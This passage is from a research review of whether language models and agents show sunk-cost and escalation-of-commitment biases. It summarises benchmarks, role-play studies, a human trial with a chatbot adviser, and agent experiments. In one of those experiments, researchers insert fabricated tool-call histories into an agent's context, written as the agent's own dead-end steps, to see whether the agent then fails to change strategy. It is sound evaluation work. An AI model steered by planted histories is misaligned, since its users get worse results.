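| Stage where the effect should first appear | Pretraining | Preference tuning | Training on checkable tasks |
| A larger past expense, with the same progress made | More continuing | More continuing if raters respond to the amount | No change |
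| The model's character chose the project itself | More continuing, if people do the same | Depends on the raters | No change |
| Change in training that should reduce it | Different text | Different labels, or a penalty in the reward | A charge for each attempt, or credit for stopping in time |

Comparing versions of one model from successive training stages shows only where the effect grows. If a model gives sunk-cost answers 10% of the time after pretraining and 45% after training on raters' judgments, both stages contribute. A stronger experiment changes one stage and keeps the others the same. Tice and colleagues (2026), cited by Marks and colleagues, added descriptions of AI systems behaving badly or well to the pretraining text and found that the tuned assistants behaved worse or better accordingly. A similar experiment on sunk costs would add stories of people who persist because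 of what they have spent, or who cut their losses, and then apply identical tuning.

Researchers could test the raters' influence more easily, without training a model. They could write pairs of answers that recommend continuing or stopping, match them for length and tone, and have a reward model score them with and without a past investment in the question. If the investment raises the score of "continue" relative to "stop", raters' preferences are a plausible source of the bias. If it doesn't, that reward model's scores wouldn't encourage a new sunk-cost effect on those questions, though generally higher scores for "continue" could still enlarge an existing one.

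Even a base model may not reflect only human writing. Marks and colleagues note that pretraining text now contains the output of earlier AI assistants. A habit that raters instilled in one generation of models could therefore appear in the next generation's base model and be mistaken for one learned from human writing.

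## Tests that add a past investment to a written decision

The most direct way to test a language model for a sunk-cost effect is to give it the same decision twice, once with a past investment and once without. In one version, a company has spent 9 million dollars on a warehouse system and must decide whether to spend the last million. In the other, the company received the same nearly finished system as a gift. The remaining cost and the prospects are identical. The bias score is the share of answers in favour of continuing when the company paid, minus the share when it didn't. A model that favours continuing 70% of the time when the company paid and 40% of the time when the system was a gift scores 0.30.

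This design works better with models than with people. A person who has read one version will recognise the other, so psychologists usually give each version to a different group. A model starts every conversation afresh, so researchers can give it both versions hundreds of times. A setting called temperature controls how much its answers vary. At 0 the model always picks the most probable token, and at higher values it picks less probable ones more often.

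A model scores zero if it always recommends continuing or always recommends stopping, so a score of zero is not a sign of good judgement.

### Twelve conditions without an effect

Joy Bose, an independent researcher, ran a paired test of this kind on gpt-oss-120B for *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*. Bose's benchmark, PsyAgentBench, repeats well-known psychology experiments on models and varies three features of the prompt:

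- The prompt either names the experiment or presents the task as routine work.
- The story is either the textbook one or a new one with the same structure and invented content. For sunk costs, the new stories are about invented business projects.
- The model gets no persona, a sentence describing it as warm, cooperative and attached to group harmony, or a sentence describing it as sceptical, independent-minded and comfortable with disagreement.

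These choices combine into twelve conditions. Bose ran 160 trials in each, at a temperature of 0.7, and measured how much more often the model continued when the story mentioned a past investment.

The difference was 0.000 in nine of the twelve conditions. The other three all used the sceptical persona and had differences of 0.006, −0.013 and −0.019, which correspond to one, two and three answers in 160. The two negative differences are in the opposite direction to the human sunk-cost effect.

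The same model did reproduce other human effects, sometimes strongly, though this often depended on the prompt. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, a participant says which of several lines matches another in length after a group of actors has unanimously given a wrong answer. gpt-oss-120B never followed the group when the prompt presented this as a routine task, but it did so on 83.3% of the trials that counted when the prompt named the experiment. In some of these answers, it stated the correct length and then gave the group's answer.

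The table gives the results for gpt-oss-120B without a persona. Framing means preferring a sure outcome more often when it is described as a gain than as a loss. Anchoring means an estimate moves towards a number mentioned in the question, and a score of 1 means the model returned that number.

| Effect | People | Textbook story, not named | Textbook story, named | Invented story, not named | Invented story, named |
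|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | 0.37 | 0.000 | 0.833 | 0.000 | 0.392 |
| Framing | 0.50 | 0.020 | 0.619 | 0.019 | 0.787 |
| Anchoring | 0.49 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.951 | 1.010 |
| Sunk cost | 0.35 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Naming the experiment was enough to make gpt-oss-120B show conformity and framing effects, so it could act like a typical human subject when prompted to. It didn't do so for sunk costs, possibly because the name indicates the right answer. "Sunk cost" is usually followed by "fallacy", whereas accounts of Asch's experiment mostly describe what the participants did. The persona sentences did affect the model's answers, since the sceptical one changed the framing effect on the textbook story from 0.619 to −0.319.

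Bose suggests that the feelings behind the sunk-cost effect in people, such as pride and anticipated regret, may have no counterpart in a model answering a written question. Bose acknowledges that a test of behaviour can't show whether this is true. The zeros also have a simpler explanation.

### Did the stories leave room for an effect?

Bose's stories state that abandoning the project is more cost-effective, whereas Arkes and Blumer's students had to work out for themselves what the rival plane meant for the project. A model that accepts Bose's statement will abandon the project whether or not anyone has already spent money on it.

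The zeros suggest that this happened. If gpt-oss-120B had chosen to continue in about half of its answers to both versions, two independent sets of 160 answers would contain exactly the same number of "continue" answers less than 5% of the time. An exact match in nine of twelve conditions is far more likely if the answers were nearly unanimous, presumably in favour of stopping.

When nearly all the answers are the same, a moderate bias is hard to detect. Suppose the model has a 0.1% chance of continuing in these stories, and a past investment triples the odds. In an evenly balanced decision, that would raise the share who continue from 50% to 75%. Here it would raise the rate from 0.1% to only 0.3%, or about one extra decision to continue for every three conditions.

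A bias as strong as the one in the airline story would still have shown. Among Arkes and Blumer's students, the odds of approving the last payment rose about 29-fold, from 10 against 50 to 41 against 7. The same increase in odds would raise a 0.1% rate of continuing to almost 3%, adding about four such answers in every condition, and Bose saw nothing like that. The result counts against a bias of that strength in gpt-oss-120B, unless the stories had made continuing even rarer than one in a thousand. It is little evidence against a weaker bias. Detecting one would require stories that leave the model unsure whether to continue when there is no past investment.

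### When the model has read the experiment

The airline story is also so famous that models have probably read it in training, a problem researchers call contamination. A model will look biased if it repeats the students' answers and rational if it repeats the economist's verdict. Either answer is weak evidence of how the model would handle a decision it has not read about.

PsyAgentBench uses invented stories to detect this. Their value is clearest in the conformity results for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. When the experiment was named and the model had the warm persona, it followed the group on 46.2% of trials with the textbook lines, but on only 3.8% when the task was to match strings of invented symbols. Most of its apparent conformity therefore depended on familiar content. In the same comparison, the rate for gpt-oss-120B fell only from 96.7% to 85.8%. The two models aren't perfectly comparable,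 because the Llama models sometimes got the symbols wrong even without a group to mislead them.

Framing, by contrast, had a larger effect on the invented story than on the textbook one. A model that was only repeating the published result should have shown the opposite. Bose points out that the model could still have learned the general pattern of a framing experiment and applied it to new material.

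The same reservation applies to sunk costs. Since gpt-oss-120B also scored zero on the invented projects, its score can't come only from having memorised the airline story. But it may still have recognised the experiment without being told its name, because the invented stories also describe a company that has spent a lot on a failing project. Bose proposes two tests that the study did not include. One would check whether models recognise an experiment from its structure alone, and the other would give the experiment the wrong name to see whether their answers follow the name or the task.

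A model that learns the sunk-cost rule from text and applies it has learned something useful, like a student who hears about sunk costs in a lecture and then applies the idea at work. But the model may not apply the rule when the past investment is harder to notice, for example when it is scattered over months of correspondence and nobody asks outright whether to continue.

### Escalation of commitment in 20 models

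PsyAgentBench tested sunk costs on a single model. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that later work has reused, tested 20 models for 30 biases, chosen by counting how many management publications mention each one. The list includes escalation of commitment, a related bias, but not sunk cost.

For each bias, the researchers wrote two templates with gaps, a control version and a treatment version. GPT-4o then filled the gaps to fit 200 management scenarios, such as a clinical operations manager deciding whether to move a drug into its last phase of trials. In the anchoring test, for example, a manager must choose what percentage of a budget to allocate in both versions, and the treatment version begins with a question about whether the manager intends to allocate more than some number, such as 87%. There were five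 tests for each combination of scenario and bias, or 30,000 in all. The researchers checked 300 by hand and found three with flaws that might affect the result.

Each model could reason freely before it chose an option. The temperature was 0, and the researchers reversed the order of the options in half of the tests because models tend to favour certain positions in a list. The usual form of the score is

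b = k × (a₁ − a₂) / max(a₁, a₂),

where a₁ is the answer to the control version, a₂ is the answer to the treatment version, and k is 1 or −1, depending on how the test arranges its options. Some tests replace each answer with its distance from a reference point. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a positive score means that the model leans the way people do.

In the test of escalation of commitment, the prompt describes a past decision and evidence that it should have been different. The model then rates, from 0% to 100%, how strongly it intends to change the decision. The control version attributes the decision to the model, and the treatment version attributes it to somebody else. If a model answers 60% for its own decision and 80% for the other person's, the score is the 20-point gap divided by the larger answer, or 0.25.

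These are the scores of the 20 models:

| Range | Models |
|---|---|
| 0.15 to 0.17 | GPT-4o mini (0.17), Llama 3.1 70B (0.15), Mistral Large (0.15) |
| 0.10 to 0.12 | GPT-4o (0.12), GPT-3.5 Turbo (0.12), Gemini 1.5 Flash (0.11), Gemma 2 27B (0.11), Claude 3 Haiku (0.10) |
| 0.05 to 0.09 | Llama 3.1 405B (0.09), Mistral Small (0.08), Gemini 1.5 Pro (0.07), Gemma 2 9B (0.07), WizardLM-2 8x22B (0.05) |
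| 0.00 to 0.04 | Qwen2.5 72B (0.04), Llama 3.1 8B (0.03), Phi-3.5 (0.03), Llama 3.2 1B (0.02), Yi-Large (0.02), Llama 3.2 3B (0.00), WizardLM-2 7B (0.00) |

The average over the 20 models is 0.08. The published average is 0.07 because it includes a program that answered at random, which scored 0.01. Most of the models were thus slightly less willing to reverse a decision described as their own. The tendency is weaker than some others in the same benchmark. GPT-4o scored 0.12 here and 0.60 on anchoring. Five of the seven lowest scores belong to models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, but that may not be a sign of better judgement, since the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, failed to choose any option in a third of all the tests. The newest of the 20 models came out in September 2024, so all of them are several generations old.

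The score of 0.08 is not comparable with the human baseline of 0.35 for sunk costs, because it is the gap between two answers divided by the larger one, and so depends on how high the answers are. A 20-point gap between 20% and 40% gives 0.5, twice the score of the same gap between 60% and 80%. If one answer is 0% and the other is higher, the score is always at its maximum.

Like Staw's experiment, the test is limited because it varies who made the earlier decision but not how much anyone spent on it. A model that ignores past spending completely could therefore score well above zero, and a model that honours every sunk cost could score zero if it did so equally for its own decisions and other people's.

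### Two neighbouring tests in the same benchmark

Other parts of the benchmark come closer to testing what models do after a loss. One tests the disposition effect, the tendency of investors to sell shares that have risen and keep shares that have fallen. Keeping a losing share resembles continuing a failing project because the price paid for the share is sunk. In the test, the model owns one asset that has recently gained between 10% and 50% and another that has lost a similar amount, and it must choose which to sell.

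All 20 models preferred to sell the loser, the opposite of the human tendency. Their scores ranged from −0.10 for Llama 3.2 1B to −0.95 for Gemma 2 9B. This counts against the idea that models have absorbed a general attachment to losing investments. But selling the loser isn't the correct answer either, because a past rise or fall doesn't help predict future prices unless prices follow trends. The models may have learned the familiar advice to cut your losses and be overcorrecting.

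The other relevant test concerns mental accounting, the habit of treating equal sums differently depending on what they were for. It adapts a scenario by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in which people are less willing to buy a theatre ticket after losing one than after losing the same amount in cash. In the benchmark's version, a manager has permanently lost either an investment or an unrelated sum of the same size, and must decide whether to make the investment now.

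The loss is sunk in both cases, so a model whose answer depended only on future outcomes would give the same answer twice. Several models gave different answers. GPT-4o scored 0.74, Llama 3.1 70B 0.62 and Gemma 2 27B 0.56, while GPT-4o mini scored only 0.10 and GPT-3.5 Turbo was close to zero.

For some models, the description of an irrecoverable loss did change the next decision. This isn't a sunk-cost effect, because both versions describe a loss of the same size, so neither has a larger past investment. The human error in Tversky and Kahneman's story also runs in the opposite direction from a sunk-cost effect, since people who have lost a ticket are more reluctant to spend again on the same thing. The result does show that a past loss can affect a model's decision when it should be irrelevant, and that one model's score does not reliably predict another's, even when both come from the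 same developer.

### A finding that the benchmark does not contain

*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) states in its literature review that Malberg and colleagues found models recommending that failing projects continue when the text mentions sunk costs, even when expected value favours stopping. Malberg and colleagues report no such finding, and their test of escalation of commitment could not have produced it. The confusion is understandable because *CogBias* puts "sunk cost and escalation" in one category and treats their benchmark as covering it.

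Huang and colleagues report no separate figure for sunk costs or escalation of commitment in their own experiments. They gave 100 pairs of questions for each of the 30 biases to GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, and combined the results into one score for "judgment". On average, the answers moved by −4.3, −7.7 and −2.7 percentage points between the control and treatment versions. These averages are hard to interpret because the direction that indicates bias varies between tests, so movements that indicate bias can cancel out. They also report that about 20% of the judgment pairs met their criterion for bias, a movement of more than one step on the answer scale.

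Huang and colleagues also examined the internal activity of the two models whose weights are public. They added brief guidance to each question, saying that earlier examples either are or aren't a reliable guide to the future. A simple classifier identified which guidance was present from the model's internal activity, with 99.8% accuracy for the judgment questions. Subtracting the corresponding pattern from that activity while the model was answering reduced the judgment bias score by about 28%.

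This result is limited evidence about sunk costs. The guidance was about learning from examples and never mentioned past spending. When the researchers subtracted random patterns of the same size instead, the bias scores fell by about as much, with no statistically significant difference for any of the four groups of biases in either model. The intervention may therefore have worked by disturbing the models in general rather than by removing a particular error.

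### Why wording can matter more than the number of answers

*Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (Pagliaro, 2026) used paired control and treatment prompts to test eight models for eleven biases, including the sunk-cost effect. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, which summarises the work, reports that sunk-cost effects were weak to negligible in all eight models. This agrees with Bose's zeros, which came from a single model.

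Pagliaro's method divides the uncertainty about each bias into a statistical part, from the randomness of the model's answers, and a systematic part, from the choice of wording. For most of the biases, the wording contributed more.

A formula shows why this matters. Suppose that researchers write V versions of a vignette pair and collect n pairs of answers to each. Let σ be the spread of the difference within single pairs of answers, and let τ be how much the true effect varies from one wording to the next. The standard error of the average effect, which is its typical distance from the truth, is then

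√(τ²/V + σ²/(Vn)).

Suppose a test uses five wordings, with 200 pairs of answers for each. If the model is evenly divided, σ is about 0.71, and the randomness of its answers contributes an error of 0.022. If the true effect varies between wordings by about 0.10, the choice of wordings contributes an error of 0.045. The combined error is 0.05, the square root of the sum of the two squares.

If the average effect in this example is 0.08, researchers who treat all 1,000 pairs as independent will compare it with 0.022 and call it clearly significant. If they instead treat each wording as one observation, they will compare it with 0.05 and conclude that the effect could be due to the particular wordings used. Pagliaro found many effects that were significant in an analysis of individual trials but failed a cautious test across wordings.

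Collecting ten times as many answers to the same five wordings would reduce the total error only from 0.050 to 0.045. Spreading the original 1,000 pairs over 50 wordings instead would reduce it to 0.026.

In PsyAgentBench, Bose used only one fixed scenario for the textbook version of each experiment and one for the invented version. The 160 trials in a condition show how consistently gpt-oss-120B answers a particular story, but not how it would answer other stories about money already spent. The benchmark by Malberg and colleagues is much better, with 200 scenarios, but it builds every test of a given bias from the same pair of templates. A quirk in the template for escalation of commitment would appear in all 1,000 tests of that bias.

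### Instructions to be rational

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that a prompt can also reduce models' biases by telling them to make rational decisions. The paper's abstract reports results for preference tasks and belief tasks but none for sunk costs, so the finding applies to sunk costs only by analogy.

Huang and colleagues got worse results from a similar instruction, which told models to think carefully and decide only on objective facts and expected outcomes. It lowered overall accuracy on the judgment tests by 4.4 percentage points. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 24.3% on framing but fell from 33.4% to 16.8% on mental accounting.

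The two findings may conflict less than they appear to. For the judgment tests, Huang and colleagues counted an answer as accurate if it matched the model's answer to the control version. An instruction that made a model reconsider the whole question could therefore lower its accuracy even if the new answer was better. Experiments designed to reveal human errors, like those Bini and colleagues used, often have a correct answer that doesn't depend on what the model said before. Still, the mental-accounting result is a reason not to assume that asking a model to be rational will make it disregard a past loss.

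If a prompt tells the model to be rational, a score of zero shows only how the model behaves with an instruction that ordinary users seldom give. Bose's stories included similar guidance, since they stated which option was more cost-effective. Someone asking for advice about their own failing business is unlikely to include that information, and may not know it.

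## Role-played investors and advice to people

A written decision problem can also assign the model a role. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) cast o4-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons step by step before it answers, as an investor, an adviser, one of a pair of managers, and an executive under pressure. They ran 6,500 trials across four studies. The model showed almost no escalation of commitment in the first two studies but seemed to show a great deal in the last two. They conclude that social and personal pressure can bring out a bias that a plain question doesn't, though the two large effects only weakly support that conclusion.

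### The investor and the adviser

Study 1 repeats Staw's experiment on responsibility for a failed investment, with o4-mini as the manager who divides $20 million between two divisions. When the first investment had turned out badly, the model gave the failing division an average of $4.65 million if it had made that investment itself and $5.18 million if it had not. This slight difference is the reverse of Staw's finding that students gave more when they were responsible for the failure.

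This result is more informative than Bose's zeros because the failing division still received about a quarter of the money, so the amount could have risen or fallen. The half-million difference is under 3% of the budget. It is also in the opposite direction to the scores of Malberg and colleagues, who tested older models that were mostly a little less willing to reverse their own decisions than other people's.

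The human pattern is uncertain too. FORRT lists failed and mixed replications, and *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support for Staw. Study 1 also has the same limit as Staw's design, so it can't show whether sunk costs influence o4-mini's decisions.

In Study 2 the model advised an executive instead of deciding for itself, and Barkett and colleagues again found little escalation of commitment. But how often it gave its support after good outcomes is hard to reconcile with Study 1. A model that reasons the same way as an investor and as an adviser should give matching answers. Unless the mismatch is explained, Study 2 adds little to Study 1.

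### Two models deciding together

In Study 3, two models discussed the investment. In 249 trials, one played a vice-president who took advice and then decided alone. In 251 trials, the two were peers who decided jointly. Barkett and colleagues counted escalation of commitment in 115 of the vice-president trials (46.2%) and 249 of the peer trials (99.2%).

These counts reproduce the published test statistic, so they are probably what the researchers observed. The amounts of money don't add up, however. The results table gives the average share of funds that went to one division, consumer products, as 0.462 with a vice-president and 0.992 with peers. Those are the rates of escalation of commitment again. If they were also the average shares, the average over all trials would be

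(249 × 0.462 + 251 × 0.992) / 500 = 0.728,

but the reported average is 0.487. Somebody may have copied the rates into the wrong column. Whatever the cause, the study gives no reliable figure for how much money either kind of pair committed.

A more serious problem is that in every trial the models were responsible for an earlier choice that had gone badly. If two peers nearly always kept the existing plan because it was the one proposal both had already accepted, they would keep it after a failure or a success, and perhaps even if they had inherited it. The study would still record 99% escalation of commitment, although neither the failure nor their responsibility for it had influenced them. The 53-point gap between peers and hierarchies suggests that the structure of a discussion can strongly affect what models decide, but it doesn't show that a past investment played any part.

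Barkett and colleagues don't treat the result consistently either. They warn that deliberation among peers may amplify bias, but elsewhere in their discussion they group Study 3 with the first two studies as evidence of rational decision-making.

### An executive with a personal stake

In Study 4, o4-mini played an executive who had championed a division that was now failing, and whose career and stock options depended on it. Across 2,000 trials, the model gave the division an average of 68.95% of a $50 million budget, and in 97% of trials it gave at least 60%.

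The study had no control condition, so Barkett and colleagues treated 50% as neutral and compared the average allocation with it. But an even split is not inherently neutral, since a sensible manager would give nothing to a hopeless division and might give most of the budget to one that needed it for a promising recovery. Using the quarter of the budget that o4-mini gave the failing division in Study 1 as the baseline would make the effect look larger, but that study used a different scenario and budget.

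Barkett and colleagues also attribute about 44% of the variance in the answers to the executive's personal attachment. This can't be right, because the attachment was the same in every trial and so can't explain why the answers differed.

The large number of trials is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of the answers were identical. The lower quartile and the median are both 64.61%, and the upper quartile and the maximum are both 83.60%, so at least a quarter of the answers must have been 64.61% and at least another quarter 83.60%. These are odd figures for a model to give hundreds of times. Something in the prompt may have suggested them, or they may come from how the researchers processed the answers.

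Even with a good control, the executive's stock options would be a problem, because they give a selfish reason to continue. Suppose that each million dollars moved to the failing division costs the company 400,000 dollars in expected profit and raises the division's chance of survival by one percentage point. If the executive owns 0.1% of the company and the division's survival is worth 500,000 dollars to them, they can expect to gain 5,000 dollars and lose 400 for each million moved. Funding the division would therefore benefit the executive at the shareholders' expense, even if the company had never spent anything on it before.

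A better experiment would vary the past investment and the personal stake separately. If o4-mini allocated more when only the stake was larger, it would be serving its character's interests, but if it allocated more when only the past investment was larger, that would be a sunk-cost effect. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that the scenario is extreme and may not resemble typical uses of a model, but they conclude that it reveals a capacity for escalation of commitment. In their scenario, however, the model's character had strong reasons to save the division it gave money to.

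### A bias of the model or of its character

Even a properly controlled effect would not show whether the bias was the model's or its character's. A model *has* a sunk-cost bias if past spending distorts its own judgement of what to do. If it instead judges that past spending would sway its character, and answers accordingly, it *portrays* the bias.

A model that plays a human character may be accurate in portraying the bias. Participants in the experiments in *Sunk cost predictions as theory of mind* expected human adults, children and even robots to be biased by sunk costs. They might find it unrealistic for an executive to calmly abandon the division that had made his name.

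Models don't portray people faithfully by default, though. *MotiveBench* (Yong, Lian and colleagues, 2025) tested seven families of models on 600 questions about human motives and found that the models tended to be too rational and idealistic. Similarly, in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026), models without a persona did not reproduce the human pattern of arguing towards the conclusion one wants, but the paper cites two earlier studies in which personalities in the prompt produced something like it. This would fit the contrast between o4-mini's results in plain roles and its results as a richly described executive. The one-sentence personas in PsyAgentBench, which produced no sunk-cost effect, may have given the model too little to portray.

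Models may show a bias of their own when they give financial advice. *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* reports that irrelevant cues changed which investment eight GPT models recommended, even though their probability estimates stayed close to correct. The newest model tested was GPT-5.4. The cues had nothing to do with sunk costs, but comparing estimates with choices would also be useful in Study 4. Researchers could ask o4-mini, out of character, how the failing division is likely to do and what the company should spend on it. If the model recommends cutting the division's funding, it was portraying a generous executive, but if it still recommends the same large allocation, the bias is more likely its own.

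A social scientist who uses a model to simulate investors needs it to reproduce sunk-cost bias, because a model that never honours sunk costs would be a poor substitute for people. Someone deciding whether to trust the model's ordinary advice needs to know whether the bias disappears when the model stops playing an investor.

If a company's purchasing system runs on a model prompted to play a founder who never gives up, the company loses just as much from sunk-cost decisions whether the model has the bias or is only acting. The difference matters when fixing the problem, because editing the prompt should remove a portrayed bias but may not remove one that came from training.

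Personas can also reduce accuracy where they should be irrelevant. *Bias Runs Deep* (2023) reports that scores on reasoning questions were 33% lower on average when models were given the persona of a physically disabled person than when they were given an able-bodied one. The models in that study are old. A model's ability to answer correctly in another role doesn't help a user who receives a wrong answer.

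A role can improve decisions too. The rationality prompt that Bini and colleagues tested told models to think of themselves as a rational investor who maximises expected utility. The improvement was modest, and the role stopped helping when the researchers added further useful information. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British organisation that applies psychology to policy, describes a study with a similar result in *AI & Human Behaviour* (2025). The most effective prompt in that study, according to BIT, told the model to adopt the identity of somebody who answers slowly and thoughtfully.

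### What a model's advice did to people's choices

Barkett and colleagues measured the advice a model gives, but not its effect on the person who receives it. BIT ran a trial on that effect in August 2025, with a final sample of 3,793 adults from the UK and the US. In the sunk-cost question of BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), participants imagined organising a club's annual meeting. They had booked a hotel room, and then the local library offered a better room for free. Half were told they had already paid a non-refundable 300 pounds or dollars for the hotel. The other half were told they had paid a non-refundable deposit of 30 and still owed 270.

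BIT randomly assigned people to four groups. One had no model. Another could click to chat with "Pip", a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash whose instructions included the question. A third had to send Pip at least one message before answering. The last group also had to use Pip, but BIT had told that version to ask questions that encourage reflection and not to give answers.

The percentages below are the shares who kept the hotel, worked out from BIT's regression results and rounded.

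| Access to Pip | 30 paid, 270 owed | 300 paid | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 52% | 29 |
| Optional | 24% | 47% | 23 |
| Required | 16% | 32% | 16 |
| Required, reflective version | 30% | 53% | 24 |

Pip's advice was that the library was better regardless of what people had spent, which is the textbook answer. Among people who had to consult Pip, the gap was 13 points smaller than among people without a model. The reductions in the other two groups were not statistically significant.

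The reflective version, which asked people to think harder, narrowed the gap without leading more of them to the better room, so the gap alone is a poor measure of good judgement. People who used it kept the hotel after paying 300 about as often as people without a model did. Their gap was smaller because more of them chose the hotel in the other scenario, where it was worse than the library and would cost another 270.

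BIT calls the gap a sunk-cost effect, but the two versions also differ in future costs. An organiser might, for example, be willing to pay 50 pounds to avoid telling everyone about a change of venue. If 300 pounds has already been paid, keeping the hotel costs nothing more, so this organiser stays. If 270 pounds is still owed, the organiser moves to the library. Both choices follow the forward-value rule, yet they add to the gap. The comparison between groups still suggests that Pip changed people's choices, because all four groups saw the same two versions, but it doesn't show how much of the change came from reducing the fallacy. A question with nothing left to pay in either version would isolate the sunk-cost effect better.

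People also left the trial at different rates: 94% finished without a model, 83% when Pip was optional, 70% when it was required and 65% with the reflective version. Pip took up to ten seconds to reply, and those who stayed may have been more patient or more open to advice.

BIT calculated that, in the worst case, accounting for the missing people could greatly shrink the sunk-cost result or even reverse it. A rough version of the calculation removes about 26% of the people in the group without a model, to match the losses in the group that had to use Pip. If everyone removed had kept the hotel in the 300 version and chosen the library in the other, the gap without a model would fall from 29 points to about 5, well below the 16 points with Pip.

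That case is far-fetched, since impatience would have to select opposite kinds of people depending on which version they read. BIT also analysed all 4,412 people who answered the sunk-cost question, including those who dropped out later. In that larger sample, the gap was about 27 points without a model and 14 when Pip was required. The reduction is therefore probably real, though its size is uncertain.

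The same model made another bias worse. In a question about magazine subscriptions, half the participants saw an extra option, the print edition alone, at the same price as print and online access together. This "decoy" is meant to make the expensive bundle look like good value. It lowered the share who chose the cheap online subscription by about 10 percentage points among people without a model and by about 30 among those who had to consult Pip. In BIT's own tests of the question, Pip could correctly identify the decoy and then recommend the bundle because it compared well with the decoy. A model that gives good advice about sunk costs may therefore still handle a related bias badly, even when it can name the bias.

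BIT then removed Pip and asked everyone about a film with terrible reviews, to see whether people had learned anything. People who had been told they had paid 300 for the hotel were now told they held a non-refundable cinema ticket, and the others were told they had not yet bought one. The size of the sunk-cost effect did not differ significantly between the four groups. Pip's advice had changed people's answers about the hotel, but there was no sign that they applied the principle to a new case a few minutes later. The film question has the same flaw as the hotel question, because people without a ticket would still have to pay for one.

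Harmful influence may last longer. *AI & Human Behaviour* cites a study in which clinicians who had used a biased model for diagnosis kept making biased judgements after they lost access to it. The two findings are compatible because the clinicians were still doing the task the model had misled them on, while BIT's participants had to recognise that a bad film and a hotel booking involve the same problem.

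## Agents that inherit a record of failed work

In the tests so far, the prompt described a past investment, and the model made one decision about it. An agent, by contrast, works from a record of its own past effort. The model writes an action, such as a search, and a program performs it and adds the result to the context, the text the model reads before writing each new action. After 40 steps, the context holds 40 actions and their results, all of which can affect what the model writes next. A record of failed searches could therefore keep an agent searching in the same place even if nobody mentions an investment.

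The record also contains information that a good decision should use, so a test needs a standard for how past steps ought to matter.

### A stopping rule for agents

Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, derives a standard for an agent that can hand its task to a stronger model. Let T be the number of steps the whole task takes and t the number already taken. Each step costs κ, handing over costs γ, and a wrong final answer costs L. The stronger model answers correctly with probability q, and the agent answers correctly with probability b if it finishes alone. Counted from the start of the task, the expected costs are:

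- hand over now: tκ + γ + (1 − q)L
- finish alone: tκ + (T − t)κ + (1 − b)L

The steps already taken cost tκ either way, so that term cancels, as the 9 million dollars did in the forward-value rule. The agent should hand over if

b < q − γ/L + (T − t)κ/L.

In Shaikh's simulation, T is 40, κ is 0.002, γ is 0.15, L is 1 and q is 0.9. The agent should hand over if b, its estimate of its chances, is below 0.81 after 10 steps or below 0.77 after 30. An agent with an estimate of 0.79 should therefore hand over after 10 steps but finish alone after 30. The later decision is a response to the 10 steps that remain, not the 30 already taken, but an observer might mistake it for a sunk-cost effect.

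Past steps also matter as evidence about b. Suppose an agent starts with a 60% chance of success (odds of 1.5), and each fruitless step is twice as likely in an attempt that will fail as in one that will succeed. Three fruitless steps lower the odds to 0.19, or a 16% chance. So a record of failure should normally make an agent more willing to change course.

The simple rule leaves out the option of taking one more step and then deciding again. Shaikh's full solution includes that option, and past costs don't affect its decisions either. Each step in the simulation costs so little that the full solution continues even at very poor odds. Until the last step, it hands over only when b falls below a threshold that rises from 0.02 to 0.08. It produced 96.0% correct answers at an average cost of 0.111, compared with 93.4% at 0.129 for the simple rule. Continuing at poor odds can therefore be correct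 when another step adds little cost.

Both versions depend on the agent's estimate of its own chances of success. When Shaikh made some doomed attempts look like successful ones, accuracy fell from 95.2% to as low as 85.7%. An overconfident agent will persist too long even if it ignores sunk costs.

The same reasoning applies to an agent that could change its search strategy, but the cost and prospects to consider are those of the new strategy rather than the stronger model.

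### Ten steps along the wrong path

In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) tested whether a record of unproductive work makes an agent less likely to change strategy. They used a program to generate 200 small fictional worlds, each with 19 to 29 documents of about 18 words. Because the names and facts are invented, a model can't answer from memory.

One question is which organisation the curator of the Norwick Trials founded. Answering it requires facts from four documents: the curator came from the Halcyon Observatory delegation; Dagny Hollman led that delegation and served as curator; Hollman left in 1951 to start an organisation in Harrowgate; and Cobalt Laboratories began there that year with Hollman as its director. Another chain of documents leads from the organising committee through Ilsa Kalvane to Meridian Analytics, a firm unrelated to the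 answer.

The agent had 12 calls, each of which it could use to search by keyword or open a document. Before it started, Xiao and Yu placed 0, 2, 5 or 10 fabricated steps in its context, written as the agent's own searches and paired with the results the search tool would have returned. These steps did not count toward the 12 calls. The dead-end histories followed the committee route. For comparison, the researchers also wrote a neutral history of ten searches, with the same layout and a length within 5%, using documents unrelated to either route.

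Xiao and Yu counted a run as a switch of strategy if at least one of the agent's searches returned mostly documents from the productive route. Let p₀ be the share of runs with a switch when there is no history, p_N the share after the neutral history and p_D the share after ten dead-end steps. The total drop then splits in two:

p₀ − p_D = (p₀ − p_N) + (p_N − p_D).

The first bracket is the effect of having a long context, and the second is the effect of the dead-end history's content. For Qwen3-Next, an open-weight model from Alibaba, switching fell from 100% with no history to 87% with the neutral history and 23.5% with the dead-end one. Of the total drop of 76.5 points, 13 come from length and 63.5 from content.

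This comparison covered nine models. It excluded a tenth, Claude Fable 5, because that model has a safety filter that rejects fabricated tool records. All nine switched in every run when they were given no history.

| Model | Switched after neutral history | Switched after dead-end history | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 87.0% | 23.5% | 63.5 |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 82.6% | 17.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 85.0% | 15.0 |
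| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 92.0% | 8.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 92.5% | 7.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 93.3% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 95.0% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% | 96.4% | 3.6 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 100% | 0.0 |

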